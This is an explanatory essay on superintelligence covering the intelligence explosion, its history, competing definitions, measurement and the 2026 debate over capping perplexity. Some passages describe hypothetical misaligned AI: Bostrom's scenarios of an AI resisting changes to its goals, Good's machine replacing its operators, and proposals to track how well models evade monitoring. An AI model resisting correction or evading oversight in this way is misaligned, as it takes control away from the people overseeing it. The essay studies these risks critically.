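# Superintelligence: definitions, the intelligence explosion, and the fear of one irreversible error

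## What is the idea, and where did it come from?

Superintelligence means an artificial intelligence far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. Most discussion of the idea goes back to a single passage in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a British statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War.

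Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could outdo its own designers and produce a better successor. He thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that human intelligence would fall far behind. His famous conclusion was that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make".

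Good's sentence goes on to add a proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often drop this part. The quotation site organism.earth, for instance, puts a full stop after "make". The proviso makes Good's forecast that humans will not need to invent anything else depend on a condition that nobody in 1965 knew how to meet. The condition is also strange because it relies on the machine to tell its designers how to control it. That only works if the machine is already willing to help, which is most of what the designers would want to be sure of.

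Good was nonetheless an enthusiast. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and much of it is about how to build one. He expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

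### Before and after Good

The worry that machines will supplant people is older than the argument for an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it to 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors and urged them to destroy every machine. Butler had no mechanism beyond steady improvement. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to one in 1949, in lectures about automata, machines that can build other machines. He held that machines below a critical level of complexity can only produce something simpler than themselves, while those above it can produce something more complex, in a process that "can become explosive". Von Neumann was talking about construction in general, not intelligence, but the same kind of threshold appears in modern mathematical models of AI that improves AI.

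Turing came closer to the idea in 1951. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage they would take control. In another remark that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), he imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he thought, we should feel greatly humbled.

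Good put forward a first version of the intelligence explosion idea in 1959, in blunter terms than he used in 1965. He wrote that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he considered the off switch and found it inadequate. As Muehlhauser quotes him, a machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. Good advised watching the machine's "motivation", as one does with politicians, and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

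The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the event its best-known name, the Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) stressed above all that our models of the future would stop working once minds greater than ours drove progress. He quoted Good's passage with the proviso intact, but objected that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

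Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to turn these speculations into a field of study. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and gives the institute's purpose as reducing the risk that one would end in catastrophe. Bostrom first tried to quantify the matter.

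Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. It has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses, which carry signals about 100 times a second at perhaps 5 bits a signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated only 10¹⁴, based on what the retina does. Bostrom expected the best supercomputers to reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008, and IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it by 2005. In a postscript that year, Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Either Moravec's figure was too low, or raw computing power was not enough.

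In his next papers, Bostrom developed the idea that one mistake might be final. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined that the makers of the first superintelligence accidentally give it the wrong goals. They tell it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined that a well-meaning team of programmers makes an error that leaves the machine with making paperclips as its highest goal. Both are thought experiments, and he gave no probability for either. He still judged that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could then help against other dangers.

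Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, set out the case at length. Its central comparison, according to the Oxford Martin School's summary, is that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people could come to depend on machines in the same way. People have the advantage of making the first move. But according to the review in Reason, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Bostrom expected an AI in operation to resist any change to its final goals, so its makers would have only one chance to set them correctly.

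### From speculation to company goal

In January 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company was starting to aim beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks. Time quoted his description of the new aim as "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". By June he was describing OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else.

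That description comes from Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which also took up Good's loop. Researchers were already using AI to do AI research faster, and Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. He granted that this was not the same as a system updating its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, or at least slowish, camp in the debate over "takeoff", the field's word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. The newsletter essay *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* describes him as "hardly a disinterested observer". But investors have backed the same idea. The venture capital firm GV announced in *Recursive Superintelligence* that it was co-leading a $650 million investment, at a valuation of $4.65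 billion, in a start-up of that name that plans to teach AI to improve its own code.

The concern behind Good's proviso came up again in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that they wanted the leading laboratories to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Good had counted on a docile machine to explain how to control it. Altman and Brockman were more pessimistic, writing that even a perfectly aligned AI, if it were vastly beyond our understanding, "may also be beyond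 our control", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

### How developers build AI systems

AI companies build models, which are very large mathematical functions. A computer stores a model as a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A model takes in text, images or other data and produces an answer or a prediction.

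Training sets a model's weights; nobody writes them by hand. A program feeds the model an enormous number of examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Later stages of training strengthen whatever behaviour people or automatic checks score highly. Engineers therefore choose the examples and the scoring but not the finished weights, and they can only partly work out from the weights why a model behaves as it does.

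Running a model, which engineers also call inference, is separate from training it and means using the finished weights to produce answers. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but afterwards a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. This matters because, as Bostrom saw in 1998, if one machine masters a field, others can load its weights and have the same mastery at once, whereas every human physicist has to start with arithmetic.

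An agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Software gives the model tools, such as a web browser or the ability to write and run programs, and returns the result of each action to the model. The model can then work through a task with many steps with little supervision. A company that wants AI to do AI research would use agents because they can write the code for an experiment, run it, read the results and choose the next experiment.

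All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and test research ideas. More compute usually produces a better model, but so do better methods, which are measured by algorithmic efficiency. If a new training technique reaches the same performance with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, and a laboratory can do with its existing chips what used to take twice as many. Researchers multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, so a laboratory with three times the chips and twice the efficiency has six times the effective compute. Chips come from factories that take years to build, while a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost immediately. A loop of self-improvement that needed only better algorithms could therefore in principle run much faster than one that had to wait for new chips.

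Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. It is the closest modern concept to Good's docility, but it requires more. The machine in Bostrom's story of the mathematical problem was perfectly docile. It did what the person asked, which caused trouble because the request left out much of what the person meant.

### Three separate claims

People who argue about superintelligence are often arguing about three claims at once. The first is that such a system is possible. The second is that AI that improves AI could set off a rapid feedback loop, so that years of progress take months or less. The third is that a single mistake in making such a system could be final, because nobody would be left in a position to correct it. Good's passage touches on all three but argues only for the second, the intelligence explosion, and does so in a single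 step. He introduces the machine by definition ("Let an ultraintelligent machine be defined…"), which does not show that anyone can build it, and he mentions the danger only in the proviso.

Each claim can be true without the others. Superintelligence might be possible but arrive slowly, with no explosion. Bostrom described one such route in 1998. If engineers had an AI of human ability and doubled the speed of their chips every eighteen months, the AI would think twice as fast after each doubling, even if its software never improved. The makers of a superintelligence that arrived this way might be able to find and repair its faults.

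A rapid loop, for its part, need not end in superintelligence. Automated research could race ahead for a year and then run short of ideas, data or chips while the best systems still fell behind people in many fields. (If superintelligence did arrive by way of the loop, it would of course be possible. But the loop can happen without it.)

The third claim does not depend on the other two. Butler expected machines to gain the upper hand "in the course of ages". In a modern version, governments and companies might spend decades handing control of power grids, weapons and finance to millions of AI systems, none of them cleverer than a capable person, and then find that they could not take it back. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, left open whether AI would move from human level to superintelligence abruptly or gradually, but still held that humanity's future might one day depend on the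 initial design.

An objection can therefore refute one claim without refuting the others. Showing that chip factories would stretch the loop out over decades would refute the second claim but not the first. It would also make the third less likely, since a slower arrival leaves more time to notice a mistake, but the third could still be true. Similarly, a proof that superintelligence is possible would be no evidence that it will come quickly or end badly.

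## What would count as superintelligence?

Whether anyone has built a superintelligence depends on the definition. Definitions differ mostly in whom the machine has to outperform and at how many tasks.

### Definitions in words

Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to outperform every person at every intellectual activity. Bostrom's 1998 definition was a little looser, requiring an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The fields he named included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that was superb only at calculation would not qualify. He also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do much worse than one person at some things, such as holding a conversation.

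By his 2014 book, Bostrom had settled on defining superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows for a machine with a few blind spots but doesn't specify how many.

The book also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom noted in 2009 that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and a mind sped up that much would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence runs at least as fast as a human mind and is vastly cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees, a difference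 that extra thinking time would not make up. Bostrom thought that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

In *Superintelligent*, an entry for his online reference work Arbital, Yudkowsky grades a machine's ability in each domain as subhuman, par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (better than everyone most of the time), strongly superhuman or optimal. A superintelligence has to reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. The scale includes "optimal" because in some games, such as noughts and crosses, even perfect play only gets a draw against a competent person.

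Yudkowsky concluded from this that nobody should be able to know better than a superintelligence, which makes the idea easier to test. A superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, but a person could not reliably predict that its estimate would be 10% too low, because it would already have corrected for whatever the person had noticed. Similarly, if a person can identify a plan that would serve the machine's goals better than the one it chose, the machine is probably not superintelligent.

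*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Against 30,000 experts, that means outdoing 300,000 person-years of work in a single year. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because people with better tools might meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem.

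A system that matches experts in every field but doesn't exceed them falls between these two definitions. No human is an expert in everything, and Genewein and colleagues grant that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* classes AI that does a broad range of tasks at expert level as "expert-competitive", which it ranks below superintelligence.

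Campaigners and governments also use the word. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together, which is a much higher standard. According to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), President Trump issued an executive order in September 2026 to rebrand AI as "Super Intelligence" across US federal agencies. This use of the word doesn't specify any level of ability.

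### A formula for intelligence

All of these definitions with any content measure machines against people. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of the DeepMind report, published a measure that does without the comparison. It takes an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

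- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything seen and done so far and gives the next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It includes the task as well as the world, since the rewards determine what counts as doing well.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and in which the total reward cannot exceed 1.
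- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from its first action onwards.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit in the environment's shortest program. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. If those were the only two environments, an agent that earned 0.9 in the first and nothing in the second would beat an agent that earned 0.5 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Because V counts reward from the first action, an agent that learns slowly scores lower.

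The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, starting with the weights above. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Environments that made the observation likely gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero. AIXI then compares every possible course of action by the total reward it would bring, averaged over the weighted environments, and takes the first step of the best one. It doesn't have to be programmed to explore, because if looking behind a door will probably lead to more reward later, that action already has the higher expected total. Since the score is a weighted average over environments, a chess program may still beat AIXI at chess.

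No computer, however fast, can run AIXI or calculate Υ. Both depend on K(μ), and confirming its value requires knowing that no shorter program generates the same environment. Running all the shorter programs can't settle this, because some will run forever and Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can tell which ones. A computer can keep improving its estimate by finding shorter programs, but it can never confirm that it has reached the true value.

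Approximations to AIXI exist and improve with more compute, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for each equal step in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues mention further difficulties. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot model itself as part of the world it acts in. The value of K also depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can matter in practice. Good average performance across all computable worlds also may not be what anyone wants from a machine that has to work in this one. The DeepMind paper uses the score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum with AIXI at the top, rather than applying it literally. This lets it leave the exact thresholds for AGI and ASI vague.

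### The models of late 2026 as a test case

The leading models of late 2026 are a good test of these definitions because their abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet the leading models still fail some debugging tasks in AI research that experienced people complete. Genewein and colleagues also see clear limitations in continual learning, robust planning and tasks with very long inputs.

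These models don't meet Good's definition, because debugging is an intellectual activity and some people are better at it. They don't meet Bostrom's either. His phrase "virtually all" could allow for weakness at a few debugging tasks, but the lack of continual learning is harder to excuse because it affects most kinds of work. A person who joins a project gets better at it for months, while a finished model's weights stay as training left them. The models also don't qualify as any of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. They are fast, but a speed superintelligence has to be able to do everything that a human mind can do.

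On Yudkowsky's scale, current AI models vary by domain. They are superhuman in parts of mathematics, about as good as humans in many areas, and worse than experienced people at some debugging. They also fail his test that no human can identify a better plan than the model's own, because an engineer who spots a bug the model missed can do so.

AI has arguably come close to meeting the DeepMind definition on one problem, whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. Mathematicians had wondered about this for decades, which is something like the contest that Genewein and colleagues imagine, although nobody ever organised tens of thousands of experts to attack the question, and the proof deals with the version that includes an outside force. A superintelligence would have to meet the same standard on virtually all other problems. Genewein and colleagues do not count current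 models even as AGI, because they consider them superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

Universal intelligence cannot settle whether a model is superintelligent, partly because nobody can compute it. The measure also applies to systems that learn as they go, so the proper thing to compare with AIXI would be a model's design and training method together, rather than a model that has finished training.

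Superintelligence does not yet exist by any definition that sets a real standard, because today's models lack breadth. A system could remain far ahead of people in some fields and behind them in others for years, and still change the world a great deal.

### Is there one scale?

In 2017, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which most people couldn't do, but people don't consider squirrels smarter than humans.

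Kelly is right about most comparisons. If one system is better at proofs and another at debugging, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight we give each skill. But most of the definitions above avoid this problem by requiring the machine to be ahead nearly everywhere. A machine that beats people on every dimension is ahead however those dimensions are weighted. The objection is stronger against words like "far" and "greatly", which require measuring how far ahead the machine is, and against any argument that treats intelligence as a single quantity that grows.

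A related criticism of Bostrom's book is that it uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people do; a single quantity, rather like IQ; and skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The critics say that each part of Bostrom's argument depends on a different sense. Rapid self-improvement requires a single quantity that can feed back on itself. The claim that the machine would master persuasion, hacking and strategy requires the full range of human abilities. The claim that it might devote itself to paperclips is most plausible for a machine that only predicts and plans, since one with every human ability would presumably also reflect on its goals.

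The charge shows that the argument has gaps, but it is weaker as a refutation. An AI could improve at several things at once, and the self-improvement loop requires only the abilities used in AI research. Whether other abilities would also improve depends on how AI systems work, and no definition can settle that. The critics are right that Bostrom can't assume they would without giving a reason.

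The AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) summarises his view: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires a wide range of skills. Suppose that two programs play chess equally well, but one learned from a hundred games and the other from a hundred million. They would score the same on a test of chess skill, but Chollet would consider the first much more intelligent. Today's models have trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so by his standard they may be less intelligent than their results suggest. But fears about superintelligence are mostly about what it could do, however inefficiently it learned, so the distinction would be little comfort to people facing a machine that outperformed them at everything.

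### Putting numbers on it

Even someone who accepts a single scale of intelligence has to decide how to assign numbers to it, and ordinary tests stop distinguishing between systems once scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 reached 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting their results. Superintelligence is even harder to measure this way, because if people wrote the questions and already know the answers, a perfect score shows only that the system has caught up with them.

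The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. Roughly speaking, it uses all the scores together to estimate how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so harder tests can replace those on which models already score near the maximum. On an early version of the index, the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But it is not obvious what a unit of capability is, or whether every unit represents the same amount of improvement.

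Ord's example of this problem is chess. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the odds that one player beats the other:

odds = 10^(gap / 400)

A player 400 points ahead has odds of 10 to 1, one 800 points ahead has 100 to 1, and one 1,200 points ahead has 1,000 to 1. Now imagine a chess program that gains 400 points every ten years. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line. Its odds against an opponent who never improves multiply by ten each decade, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord thinks it unclear which is better, or even whether there is a right answer. So anyone who claims that AI progress is steady or explosive should say on what scale. (Ord also shows that some questions about an intelligence explosion have the same answer on either scale.)

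Some scales can reach infinity without anything very remarkable happening. Engineers often measure a machine by the average time between failures. If an AI system stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that figure would become infinite, though its success rate would only have reached 100%. Ord makes a similar point about the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but it would not show that the model could learn from a handful of examples or have an original idea.

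### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 the problem of measurement became a practical dispute between the leading laboratories. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a yardstick for limiting AI: Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

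log-perplexity = the average of −ln p over all the tokens

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss".

Predicting the next word can be a test of intelligence, since it is hard to predict the next line of a proof without following the proof. Pachocki holds that the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a good predictor, and that the many other techniques mostly harness it. He also treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since a text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. The theory of AIXI gives this some support. AIXI relies heavily on prediction, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model on internet text can be seen as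 a limited approximation of the same process.

Pachocki also published figures that laboratories usually keep secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reported that the test text is OpenAI's internal source code. Other laboratories therefore can't simply run the same test. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

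Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that on OpenAI's own graph, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became much more capable. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. The gains came mostly from later stages, above all reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. The same post quotes Yudkowsky complaining that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. A laboratory could therefore know a model's perplexity precisely and still not know whether the next step down would bring superintelligence.

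Anthropic's chief science officer replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed it and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), gives a harder case for the proposal. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

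Kaplan's second drawback is that a laboratory could easily cheat by changing its training to worsen the loss figure without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and it would be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing AI down.

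The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Pachocki had admitted several of these problems himself. Larsen and colleagues list the four that he named: laboratories are hard to compare, perplexity is far removed from any particular dangerous ability, progress also happens outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go. It can't reach its theoretical minimum of 1 because text is never fully predictable.

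In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading laboratories are similar, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that this is far from certain, partly because a cap would give companies a stronger reason to look for other ways to improve their models.

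Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He also wants laboratories to track how capable finished models are overall, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

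## Why expect an intelligence explosion?

Good argued in a single sentence that there would unquestionably be an intelligence explosion, but later writers have disputed his argument at length. Most of its problems come from the assumption that a slightly better designer will produce a correspondingly better design, and that this will continue for many generations.

### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's sentence into an argument with premises that an opponent can pick out and deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he imagines as being as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

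1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is less dramatic than its reputation suggests. Each line of the argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to go ahead.

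Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. But our own existence is only weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce, because even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone asking the question would live on such a planet. For this reason, Chalmers relied mainly on copying the brain and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentators two years later.

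The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not extendible on its own either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010, because the leading models come from machine learning and developers have improved them by extending that method.

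The third premise is Good's step, which Chalmers makes precise. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and call the margin between them δ (delta). Suppose a machine with an advantage of δ over its creator can always build a successor with at least the same advantage over itself. Then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and so on. If δ is a ratio, and each machine is, say, 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than a hundred.

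The crucial assumption is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without proportionate gains, machines could keep improving without an intelligence explosion. If a 10% gain led to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, every machine would still design a better one, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%.

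In defence of the thesis, Chalmers compares Turing with an average person. He suggests that they differed relatively little in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that its defenders have not adequately supported. The Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Even sceptics accept that the thesis may have held then, but they doubt that it would continue to hold through a long run of self-improvement. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet much worse at designing computers, and that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything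 at all.

These are good objections to the example, and they leave the thesis with little support, but they don't show that it is false. Chalmers thinks the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on this question, and in his reply he is mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentators focused on it. He also passes on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better than another doesn't reliably turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains limit how good teachers can get. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. The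 obvious answer is that designers can replace the machine's "brain" as well as what is in it, but this removes only the limit set by the brain.

The argument needs proportionality to hold only for one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence, which is hard to define. Programming ability would be enough, provided that systems that are better at programming can write systems that are better still, and that other abilities rise along with it. Chalmers regards how far they would rise as an open question.

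He thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might be clever enough to see that creating a successor is not in its interest.

Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster but not more intelligent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a speed explosion in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that researchers who are themselves computers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four. Physical limits would stop the process before it reached infinite speed, but it might stop far above the human level.

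### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's 2014 book replaces the chain of machines with an equation for a system that improves continuously:

dI/dt = O / R

- I is the system's intelligence, and dI/dt is the rate at which it rises.
- O is optimisation power, the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system.
- R is recalcitrance, the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one more unit.

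As it stands the equation is close to a definition, and Bostrom gives no way of measuring I. The interesting part is what one assumes about O and R. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort c and that the system contributes an effort equal to its own intelligence, so that O = c + I. (Setting the two equal just fixes the unit in which we measure I.)

If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = (c + I)/R. Once the system supplies most of the effort, I grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69 × R units of time. R determines how fast this is, but the doubling time never shrinks. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the growing effort and the growing difficulty cancel out, and progress approaches a constant rate.

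To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, with R = 1/I. The equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

While the system is too weak to help, this is roughly dI/dt = cI, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / c. Bostrom sets that at 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. Now start the clock when I = c, the moment at which the system contributes as much as the people do. The solution is

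t = (1/c) × ln(2I / (c + I))

As I grows without limit, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches 2, so t approaches ln 2 / c. The system therefore reaches infinity in exactly the time one doubling used to take.

Thorstad quotes Bostrom's results as a doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold rise within 17.9 months and infinity at 18. The formula gives 7.47, 17.97 and 18, so the quoted figures are right apart from a little rounding. The first four doublings take about 7.5, 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Growth that reaches infinity in finite time is called hyperbolic, and it is much faster than exponential growth. With exponential growth at one doubling every 18 months, a thousandfold rise would take 15 years.

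The argument therefore depends on R = 1/I, which Bostrom supports with Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If constant effort produces exponential progress, the effort needed for each further unit of progress must fall in proportion to 1/I. The inference is valid, but effort was not constant, as Thorstad's data will show.

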